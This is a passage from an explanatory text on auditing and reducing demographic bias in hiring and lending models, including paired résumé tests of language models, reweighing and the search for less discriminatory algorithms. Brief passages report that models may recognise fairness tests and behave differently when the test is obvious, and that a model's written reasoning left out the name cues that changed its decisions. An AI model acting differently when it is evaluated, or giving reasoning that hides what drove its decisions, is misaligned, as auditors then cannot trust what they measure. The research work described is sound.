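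The main objection to not recording race or sex is that a disparity can't be corrected unless it is measured. Leaving ethnicity out of DUO's risk profile did not protect students with a migration background, and it made the disparity harder to prove. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) recounts that early findings relied on surnames and assessments. Those findings were enough for the Dutch cabinet to apologize, and official figures later confirmed them.

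This is a strong argument for collecting group data, but a much weaker one for letting an employer keep a list of its applicants' ethnicities. Calculating a selection rate requires only group totals, which the Dutch audit obtained without giving DUO any student's origin. Totals or voluntary answers are better than estimates. If neither is available, an assessor can estimate race for the audit alone, keep the estimates away from anyone who makes decisions about applicants, and publish the error rates for each group with the result.

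## How are language models and image generators tested?

A company may replace its screening model with a general-purpose language model that reads a résumé and a job description and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. This changes what an assessor can measure. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a traditional model learns from applications that people have already rated, while a language model can rate applicants from only a written instruction. The assessor therefore has no dataset of past applicants to compare with a reference population, and nobody can break down the model's training text by person. The developer doesn't know who will apply to the companies that use the model. Rewording the instruction can also change the decisions, so a result for one wording may not hold for another.

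The company can still compute impact ratios for its own applicants, but these don't show whether a gap comes from the model or from differences between the applicants. Gaebler and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than White applicants if selection required a 5, but at lower rates if a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in their qualifications. The researchers used a paired test to find out what the model itself contributed.

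### The paired test, step by step

The paired test, also called a correspondence experiment, comes from research on human recruiters. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in details such as the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

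To test a language model in the same way, an assessor:

1. collects résumés and removes details that reveal group membership
2. makes two or more versions of each, identical except for the name or another cue
3. asks the model to guess each applicant's group, to check that it picks up the cue
4. submits each version separately with the same instruction, and repeats this because answers can vary
5. compares the answers within each pair.

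Suppose the company tests 1,000 résumés, each with a name typical of group A and then with a name typical of group B:

| | B version selected | B version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A version selected | 500 | 60 |
| A version rejected | 30 | 410 |

The selection rates are 56% for A and 53% for B, a gap of 3 percentage points. The decision flips in 90 pairs, or 9%. Only these pairs carry information about the gap, so McNemar's test compares the 60 that favor A with the 30 that favor B:

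(|60 − 30| − 1)² ÷ (60 + 30) ≈ 9.3

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The ordinary z-test treats the 2,000 answers as if they concerned 2,000 different people and gives a z of 1.3, which is not significant. The paired test is more sensitive because both versions of a résumé have the same qualifications. If the model gives scores instead of decisions, the assessor averages the score difference within each pair.

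The share of flips is harder to interpret than the gap, because a model may give two different answers to the same résumé. If 6% of decisions flip when the company submits identical résumés twice, names may account for only a small part of the 9%. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, estimated this noise by changing only punctuation or a single word, such as "significant" to "substantial", which flipped about 5% of decisions. Changing names and other demographic details flipped 2.2% on average across 11 models and ten kinds of decision, which is no more than noise. Changing signs of prestige, such as where someone's credentials came from, flipped 5.8% overall and 10.9% in hiring. The experiment gave each model only ten cases of each kind, so it could easily have missed a small effect of names.

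The share of flips also doesn't show which group was favored. If 45 pairs had favored A and 45 had favored B, the share would still be 9%, but the gap would be zero. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the applicant's name, but the most extreme evaluative language did. In a simulation where a language model judged candidates from the summaries, these changes in language made decisions less stable in both directions, which a test of average gaps can miss.

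An assessor who tests more than two groups can make another mistake. Suppose the assessor compares the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same résumé. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *AgentFairBench* that the first gap will be about 2.25 times the second on average even if names make no difference, because six noisy numbers spread out more than two. The right comparison is with the gap between the highest and lowest scores from six runs of the same résumé.

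### What a change of name can and cannot show

If two résumés differ only in the name, the name must have caused any gap that exceeds the noise, but it is harder to tell which feature of the name was responsible. Keita and colleagues note that names also convey education, income and citizenship, and because names go in and out of fashion, they can suggest age. Using many names per group reduces the influence of any one name, but not the influence of a class difference between the groups' lists of names. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of a recruitment screening model, found small biases that came mainly through cues such as names, but it used only two names per group.

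Comparing results with a version without a name can be inconclusive, because adding any name may change a model's rating. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model rated an underqualified applicant lower with either a male or a female name than with no name, while another model rated a well-qualified applicant higher with either name.

Some researchers change more than the name to make the test more realistic. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying sex and six racial or ethnic groups through names, pronouns, memberships and descriptions. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates on average in both roles,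 by 1.0% to 2.8%.

This could mean that the models gave higher estimates for men or for decisiveness. To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. Male names, titles and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Male-coded descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

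The main weakness of the paired test is that real applicants differ in more than their names. Duke Power's diploma requirement would have passed, because it excluded workers without a diploma whatever their names. The test is therefore better at finding disparate treatment than disparate impact. Gaebler and colleagues add that a system that deletes names before scoring would also pass, even if it penalized people for other details that reveal their group. When they removed names and pronouns from the teachers' applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately.

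Language models can infer ethnicity from résumés without names, but they don't always treat the groups differently. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two sexes. The models they tested identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from languages, and 18 models tended to favor details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, kept the listed language the same on 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. Nine models still identified the intended background 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. But when the models scored the résumés, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

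*PopResume* (2026) splits the gap between groups into a direct effect of group membership and an indirect effect through other differences in the résumés. In one comparison for accounting jobs, the total gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was only 1.1 because the direct effect (5.3) and the indirect effect (4.2) were in opposite directions. A paired test would detect only the direct effect, and an impact ratio would reflect only the total gap.

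A paired test also doesn't show whether the model chooses applicants well, since random selection would pass too. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) therefore adds pairs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified and counts how often the model picks that candidate.

### What résumé experiments have found

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) describes an influential early experiment on embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers put names associated with Black or White men or women on 554 résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description, then tested whether each group made up an equal share of those selected.

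The researchers ran 27 tests each for race and sex, covering three models and nine occupations. White names had the advantage in 85.1% of the race tests. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), their later summary, gives a figure of 8.6% for Black names. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of the sex tests and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names fared worst, losing to White men's names in every test. These percentages count tests with a significant difference and don't measure its size.

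The result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the make-up of the US population. With a different way of matching frequencies, most tests could favor Black names instead. Some of the apparent racial bias may therefore have been a preference for common names, which would still harm applicants with rare names.

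Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite pattern in eight models that wrote assessments. The researchers made eight versions of each teacher's application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White applicants. The pattern persisted for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview transcripts or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

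Other studies suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could remove such gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for short, simple prompts, then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, even though the prompts still included the warnings against discrimination. With details about Meta, the gap for the model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. The gaps always favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

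Removing Meta's remarks about diversity, which Karvonen and Marks had suspected of causing the bias, made little difference. Asking three leading models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. The written reasoning did not help detect bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. The models also favored members of alumni groups at historically Black colleges. Editing the models' internal representation of race reduced this gap, which suggests that race was at least partly responsible, though the colleges' other qualities could also have contributed. The prompts were still simpler than real hiring because they typically lacked a detailed job description.

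Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model decided whether to call back the applicants in 24,024 pairs with Black and White names, based on 6,006 real job postings. GPT-3.5 called back only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 points. No later model significantly favored White names. A similar test compared men and women. These are some of the results:

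| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Neither gap for GPT-5.4 mini is significant. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models' behavior after the initial training on text. This explanation is plausible but untested, and GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023.

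Newer models show even smaller gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale than those with White names, and shortlisting rates differed by about 0.2 percentage points.

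To check whether their test could detect gaps, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They reliably recovered disparities of a quarter of a position or more, but not those of a tenth or less. The result is good evidence against large gaps in this setting. But the hiring tests used only 12 base profiles and short prompts, similar to the conditions in which Karvonen and Marks found little bias before they added company details. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes another large experiment with effects close to zero. It also describes an audit of a public employment service in which overall parity between men and women hid disparities by age and salary level.

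### Why the results disagree

Studies disagree partly because they test different models, but studies of the same model also disagree. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries when evaluating candidates one at a time. Callbacks and salaries are different decisions, and a model can favor a group in only one of them.

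Lukk suspected that the format of the question mattered too, and had 14 models assess requests for financial help. The models favored minorities when they rated requests individually but penalized some minorities when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. When they reran Lukk's requests, the effects were in the same directions as in Lukk's study, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm either one. The reversal may therefore depend on the materials Lukk used.

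Forcing a model to choose between equal candidates can create a disparity. When Chen and Xiao did not allow ties, the selection rate of one group fell to 0.39 times that of Anglo applicants, far below the four-fifths threshold. The models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they also picked résumés with an extra section more often. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured. An assessor should therefore present every pair in both orders. Many real screening systems can't declare a tie, however, so an audit of one should also test forced choices.

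Models may also detect that they are being tested, since the purpose is obvious when four applications differ only in the applicants' names. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several requests. Racial gaps averaged $36 when the requests were otherwise identical, and $121 when they also differed in ways that disguised the test. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models described transparent comparisons as tests of bias or fairness 89% of the time, and always declared a tie. But the models also always did so when candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties may just mean that the applications were equally good.

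These findings make a general verdict on a model unreliable. The best test for the hiring company uses the company's own instruction, job descriptions and answer format, and applications that vary as much as real ones do. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

### Who appears in generated images and stories

Although an image generator does not select people, it determines what the people in its images look like when the prompt does not specify this. To measure representation, an assessor generates many images from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of an engineer", records the apparent sex or race of each person, and compares the shares with a benchmark. The assessor calculates the representation ratio in the same way as for ordinary datasets.

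The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. In this example, the shares in the images are invented, while the shares of American workers are the official statistics that Wilson and Caliskan used to describe their occupations:

| Prompt | Women in images | Women in the occupation | Ratio to workforce | Ratio to an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 20% | 30.6% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
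| Human resources worker | 80% | 76.5% | 1.05 | 1.60 |
| Engineer | 30% | 15.4% | 1.95 | 0.60 |

Women are underrepresented among the chief executives by both standards. Among the engineers, they appear almost twice as often as in the workforce but less often than men.

Comparing a generator's images with labor statistics shows whether it exaggerates existing differences. But those differences may partly result from discrimination, and a generator that reproduces them may reinforce the idea that engineers are men. The statistics also vary by country, and a user in India has little reason to want images that match the American workforce. An equal split avoids treating any group as the default, but it is hard to define for race, because each group's share depends on how many groups the assessor lists. It can also misrepresent the facts. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of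 images of people after it produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War.

The benchmark should depend on the purpose of the images, as with fairness measures for decisions. Labor statistics suit a picture of today's workforce, while an equal split makes more sense for a recruitment poster meant to encourage everyone to apply. Neither benchmark determines how large a deviation is acceptable. Rismani and colleagues found that published measures of AI ethics rarely include guidance on when a result should lead to changes.

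Counting people in images also requires assigning them to categories. An invented person has no actual race or sex, so assessors can only record how the person looks to others. Viewers from different countries may disagree, and forcing them to choose between "man" and "woman" hides any ambiguity. Automatic classifiers are cheaper but can distort the count, because they may misclassify some groups far more often than others, as the systems in *Gender Shades* did. If a classifier labels a third of the women in a set of images as men but makes no errors on men, a set that is half women will seem to be one-third women. It is therefore best to use several human raters, report how often they disagree and record skin tone separately from race.

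In stories, an assessor can count pronouns and names. Pronouns are fairly clear, but inferring a character's race from a name has the same problems as inferring an applicant's race. Even when the numbers are equal, characters can be described differently. Keita and colleagues counted adjectives in the models' written recommendations and found more words about warmth for the female versions and more about agency, such as assertiveness, for the male versions. The difference shrank sharply when they excluded words they had put into the résumés.

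### Training text and system cards

Developers train language models on trillions of words and often keep this training data secret. Wilson and Caliskan could download the models they tested, but not the training data of Mistral-7B, the model they were built on. They instead counted names in Dolma, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Such counts can show that some names are rare, which helps in designing a paired test.

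An assessor cannot calculate a group's share of the people in a language model's training text, because one celebrity may appear millions of times and most authors never mention their race or sex. The assessor can count pronouns, languages, names of groups and the words that appear near them, but these counts measure mentions, not people. A group can also appear often in hostile text, so more mentions are not necessarily better. In image collections, an assessor can count the people shown, but classifying them by group raises the same problems as it does for generated images. Captions help only when they mention a person's group. If a company trains a language model further on its own past applications, it can apply the usual representation measures to that smaller dataset.

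Developers publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have reported scores on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which one did something bad, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that nobody can know, and the test measures how often the model relies on a stereotype instead. Other questions include the missing information, to check whether the model uses it even when the correct answer doesn't fit a stereotype.

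Lukk notes that benchmarks like BBQ measure stereotyped attitudes more than the distribution of jobs or money. Basu and Chakraborty warn that a model can pass such tests and still change its decision based on an applicant's name. Conversely, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may associate a surname with high status without favoring it in later decisions. A good BBQ score is therefore weak evidence about hiring, and employers still need to test the decisions they make with a language model.

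## How can a disparity be reduced?

The right remedy depends on the cause of the disparity, so a developer should find the cause before changing anything. If a hiring model makes more mistakes about group B because it learned from too few of B's applicants, training it on more of them may help. If past managers undervalued people from B, training the model on more of those managers' decisions would only teach it the same preference more reliably.

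| Possible cause | How to check | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples from a group | Train on samples of increasing size and see whether errors for the group are still falling | Collect more records |
| A biased or badly chosen label | Have someone reassess a sample of people more carefully | Correct or replace the label, as the makers of the health model did |
| A proxy | Predict group membership from the other variables | Replace the proxy with a more direct measure of the skill |
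| The cutoff | Recalculate the gap at other cutoffs | Move the cutoff |

Some gaps have none of these causes. If the labels in the hiring example are right, the 12-point gap in selection rates comes from the difference in base rates, and the company can close it only by accepting a difference in some other measure.

### Changing the training data

Collecting more data works best when the new records resemble the people the model will be used on. A developer who can't collect more data usually resamples the existing data, either by copying records from the smaller group or by dropping some from the larger one. Copying gives the smaller group more weight in training but adds no new information about it.

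Reweighing leaves the records alone and gives each one a weight that depends on its group and label:

weight = (group's share of the data × label's share of the data) ÷ share of the data with both

The numerator is the share of people who would have both the group and the label if the two were unrelated. Suppose the company trains a model on the 1,400 applicants in the hiring example. Group B makes up 28.6% of applicants, and 54.3% of all applicants are qualified, but 11.4% are both in B and qualified. The weight for qualified applicants in B is 0.286 × 0.543 ÷ 0.114 ≈ 1.36.

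| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified | 600 | 0.90 | 543 |
| Group A, unqualified | 400 | 1.14 | 457 |
| Group B, qualified | 160 | 1.36 | 217 |
| Group B, unqualified | 240 | 0.76 | 183 |

After weighting, 54.3% of each group counts as qualified, and a mistake about a qualified person from B adds 1.36 times as much to the training loss as it would without weighting. If a learning algorithm can't use weights, the developer can draw a new sample in which each record's chance of selection is proportional to its weight.

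A more intrusive method changes the labels. The developer ranks everyone with a preliminary model, then relabels the highest-ranked people labeled unqualified in B as qualified, and the same number of the lowest-ranked people labeled qualified in A as unqualified. In this example, closing the gap would take 0.2 × 1,000 × 400 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 57.1 changes in each group, which rounds up to 58.

All these corrections should be made to the training data and not to the test data. Reweighing and relabeling make the most sense when bias caused the recorded difference between the groups. If 60% of A and 40% of B really are qualified, both methods train the model on data that misrepresent that difference.

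The disparate impact remover, a method from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), changes the input variables. It finds each person's rank within their group, then replaces their value with the one at the same rank in a distribution that lies between the groups' distributions. In the paper's invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 for both sexes, with a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 both get 625, because each was two standard deviations above the average for their sex. The order within each sex stays the same, but a person's sex can no longer be inferred from the score.

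A full repair can make predictions less accurate, so a developer can instead move the scores only part of the way. A half repair would give the man 563 and the woman 688. With either version, the developer needs to know each new applicant's group to find their rank. The method also repairs one variable at a time, so a combination of repaired variables may still reveal the group. If the men's lower scores reflect a real lack of preparation, the repair removes that information from the scores the model uses.

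The paper also offers a test of whether the variables could produce a disparity at all. The developer trains a classifier to predict group membership from them and averages its error rates for the two groups. If even the best possible classifier has an average error above

1/2 − β/8

where β is the disadvantaged group's selection rate, then no model that uses those variables and selects that share of the group can fall below the four-fifths threshold. For B's selection rate of 44%, the limit is 0.445. The hiring decisions are themselves a crude way to predict group membership. Guessing A for everyone selected and B for everyone rejected is wrong for 44% of each group, just below the limit, which matches the impact ratio of just under 0.8. In practice the test can't fully clear a dataset, because a developer rarely knows whether a better classifier exists.

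### Changing how the model learns

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. A developer can add a penalty for disparity, so that training instead minimizes

error rate + λ × gap in selection rates

where λ sets how much the gap matters. The hiring model has an error rate of 20% and a gap of 12 points. Suppose another model has an error rate of 22% and a gap of 4 points. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.212 and 0.224, so the original model wins. If λ is 0.5, they are 0.26 and 0.24, and the other model wins. The penalty can just as well use the gap in true positive rates.

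With a constraint, the developer sets a maximum gap and looks for the most accurate model within it. This is harder to compute because selection rates jump whenever a person's score crosses the cutoff, so most software uses a smooth approximation of the gap. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) warn in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that a developer who relies on such approximations may wrongly conclude that no fairer model exists.

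*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) turns the constraint into a series of ordinary training problems, so a developer can keep using a standard learning algorithm. In outline, the developer:

1. trains a model with the same cost for every mistake
2. measures the gap
3. adds a cost for rejecting people from the group that the model selects too rarely
4. retrains, and keeps adjusting the costs until the gap is small enough
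5. combines the resulting models by choosing one at random for each decision.

Suppose each mistake carries a penalty of 1 and rejecting anyone from B adds a penalty of 0.25. For a person from B with probability p of being qualified, the expected penalty is 1 − p for selection and p + 0.25 for rejection. Selection has the lower expected penalty if p is above 37.5%, compared with 50% for someone from A. The company would then select the 80 people from B with a score of 2, since 40% of them are qualified. If group membership isn't an input to the model, training can only make it favor characteristics that are common in B. That will help some people from A, but not people from B who lack those characteristics.

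The random choice in the last step allows one model's disparity to offset another's. If one model favors group A by 4 points and another favors group B by 2, using the first for a third of decisions and the second for the rest gives an average gap of zero. Gillis and colleagues object that a rejected borrower could reapply until the lender happened to use a more favorable model. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on making fairness corrections hold up on new data, describes a version that avoids this by trying a grid of cost settings and keeping the single best model, which is practical when there are only a few groups to compare.

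Adversarial training uses two models. The first predicts who is qualified, and the second, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output. The first model is trained to minimize

its own prediction error − λ × the adversary's error

so it does best when its predictions are accurate but useless for identifying the group. If even a perfect adversary could do no better than chance, the selection rates would be equal. For equalized odds, the developer also gives the adversary the true label, so that it can gain only from differences between equally qualified people. A weak adversary can make the first model look fairer than it is, because a stronger one might still find the group in its output. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, a lending company's account of its own methods, says that the company first tried removing variables.

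### Changing the cutoff

A developer can also change the cutoff without changing the model. Moving a single cutoff for everyone requires no group data when the company makes a decision, but it can widen the gap. If the company selected only applicants with a 4, the impact ratio would fall from 0.79 to 0.50.

Hardt and colleagues proposed separate cutoffs for each group. To achieve equal opportunity, the company calculates each group's true positive rate at every cutoff and picks cutoffs that give the same rate. If it selects only people with a 4 from group A, the true positive rate is 75%. To match this in group B, it needs to select 120 of the 160 qualified people. Selecting everyone with a 4 gives it 90. It can find about 30 more by randomly choosing 60 of the 76 people with a 3, because half of them are qualified. B's false positive rate is then about 17%, compared with 12.5% for A.

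To satisfy equalized odds, the company must find a pair of error rates that it can achieve in both groups, which may mean making worse decisions about one group than its scores allow. The random draw is also hard to justify to the 16 people with a score of 3 whom the company rejects, although a score with more levels would leave fewer ties. Separate cutoffs use each applicant's group in the decision itself, which raises legal questions that reweighing mostly avoids.

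### Correcting a language model

A company that screens résumés with a language model can rarely retrain it from scratch. The easiest correction is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore race and sex. This leaves the model unchanged, and Karvonen and Marks found that gaps between groups could reappear when a prompt included realistic details about the employer.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on selected examples. The developer might use pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, with the same correct score for both. The risk is that the model stops reacting to names but still reacts to a college or a hobby that suggests the same group.

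A developer can also edit the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a text inside it. The developer runs the model on many pairs of texts that differ only in the group they suggest, and subtracts the average activations for one group from those for the other. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction v associated with group membership. When the model reads a new résumé with activations x, the software replaces them with

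x − (x · v) v

where x · v measures how far x extends in that direction. If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the edited version is (0, 4). Another version sets this component to the midpoint between the groups instead of zero. Editing requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. It can also miss information about the group that the model stores in other directions.

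These corrections can make a model treat matching résumés alike, but they do much less to reduce a gap that arises because one group's résumés show fewer years of experience.

### Why deleting variables often fails

American lenders usually try to reduce disparities by deleting variables from their models. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders test their models. A former regulator said that institutions often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists and ban the red ones. If a model still shows a disparity, most interviewees use "drop-one" analysis. They remove one variable, retrain the model, measure its accuracy and disparity, then put the variable back and try the next. Several called the method outdated, and one engineer said it no longer works.

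Drop-one analysis fails when variables overlap. Suppose postcode and school reveal an applicant's group equally well. If the developer removes either one and retrains the model, the model relies on the other and the gap doesn't change. The developer then wrongly concludes that neither variable contributes to the gap. Testing combinations would reveal the problem, but a model with 100 variables has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

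Deleting a protected attribute can even make matters worse, because the same fact may mean different things in different groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a gap in their careers. Most of the women took parental leave. Seventy of the women and 40 of the men are qualified. A model without data on sex gives all 200 a 55% chance of being qualified. If the company requires 60%, it rejects everyone, including the 70 qualified women. A model with that data would give the women a 70% chance, and the company would select them. The COMPAS scores that overstated women's risk of reoffending are a real example of the same problem.

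Deleting a proxy can also widen the disparity. If the company drops a skills test because people from B score lower on it, the model may rely more on which university someone attended, where the gap could be larger.

Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, recommend keeping all potentially relevant variables at first, including sensitive ones. Their argument is mainly theoretical, and it is weaker when labels are biased. For example, if the labels come from managers who undervalued women, a model given applicants' sex can copy that prejudice directly.

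### Training many models and choosing one

Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. One may therefore have a much smaller disparity than the other. To look for a less discriminatory alternative, a developer can train many models with different random starting points, samples, variables and settings, discard those that perform too poorly, and choose the one with the smallest disparity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) extends the search to different types of model, which can reach similar accuracy in very different ways.

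When a developer picks the model with the smallest measured gap out of 100, that small gap is probably partly luck, so the developer should measure it again on people whose data was not used in training or selection. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) did this on the Adult dataset, retraining models on random samples of the training data and picking the best of 100. For decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, the chosen model's gap in selection rates on new data was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average for the 100, with no significant loss of performance. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap was only 1 point smaller, and performance rose slightly. On a small German credit dataset, where the original gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

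The search also often passed over the model with the smallest gap on new data. With random forests on the Adult data, it picked that model only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing companies for rejecting a less discriminatory model may be a mistake, because companies that search in good faith will often reject one.

A few of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied train thousands of models and accept a 1% to 2% loss in performance to reduce a disparity, while others accept no loss. One interviewee said that modelers would treat a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. Another found this strictness inconsistent, since lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. The business side usually makes the final decision. Many lenders also keep demographic data from the people who build models, so one engineer's colleagues were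 told to change a model but couldn't see the results they needed to work out how. The interviews don't show how common each practice is, because the sample was not representative and left out smaller institutions.

### How far the search can go

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative. Laufer and colleagues give some mathematical support for this. They measure a model's usefulness to the company as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is now the relative cost of a false positive. When group A has the higher base rate, a model with no gap in selection rates can match any model whose usefulness is at most

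1 − min(n_A ÷ n₊, λ × n_B ÷ n₋) × gap in base rates

Here n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people. In the hiring example, with λ = 1, this comes to 1 − min(1,000 ÷ 760, 400 ÷ 640) × 0.2 = 0.875. The hiring model scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so an equally useful model with equal selection rates is mathematically possible. A model that selected all 760 qualified people and 80 of the unqualified people in B would select 60% of each group and score exactly 0.875.

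This calculation is a good answer to a company that says its disparity is an unavoidable result of unequal base rates. But it doesn't show that anyone can build the alternative, because it assumes that a model can identify qualified applicants. Real applicants' records may not contain the information needed to do that.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Applicants with identical records must get the same decision, so making selection rates exactly equal is like choosing numbers from a list to reach an exact total. Finding a nearly optimal model is much easier. A company that fully knew its applicant population could do it efficiently, which would be enough if a court ignored tiny improvements. A company with only a sample would still face the usual uncertainty about new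 applicants.

Gillis and colleagues developed a program that searches for the linear classifier with the smallest gap between groups on a given dataset, while keeping false positive and false negative rates no higher than the lender's current ones. A linear classifier is a simple model that multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and selects everyone whose total reaches a cutoff. The program returns the best classifier it found and a lower limit on the gap that any linear classifier could achieve within those error rates. If the classifier's gap equals that limit, no linear classifier can have a smaller gap on that dataset without exceeding the lender's current error rates.

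The 18 audits covered three datasets, two types of starting model and three sets of lending conditions. The program found the provably best linear model in 14 audits, and the improvements held up on new data in 15. In one credit dataset, the share of creditworthy people wrongly rejected differed by 13.9 points between those with short credit histories and everyone else, and an alternative model cut this gap to 3.3 points. Some of the other improvements look implausibly large. In one audit of the German data, the alternative wrongly rejected no creditworthy applicants, while the original rejected 36% of them. The program had probably fitted quirks of the audit sample, since there were 56 variables and only about 200 people.

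A similar problem can arise in court. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that selects every qualified person in a company's old data and everyone in its new data. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless. They therefore argue that an alternative should count only if people can reasonably expect it to perform as well and have a significantly smaller disparity in future. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether an alternative exists, given limited data. Its definition is stricter and requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group.

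Critics worry that a company could never prove it had searched enough for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when to stop. The company decides in advance what it costs to train another model and how much a smaller disparity is worth. If training costs $50 and each percentage point is worth $10,000, it should stop once the expected improvement from one more model is below 0.005 points. Because the true expected improvement is unknown, the algorithm calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability whenever the company stops. In tests on credit and housing data, each additional model after about the 60th improved results by only hundredths of a percent. Meeting this rule shows only that repeating the same training process is no longer worthwhile, and better data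 or different variables might still reduce the disparity.

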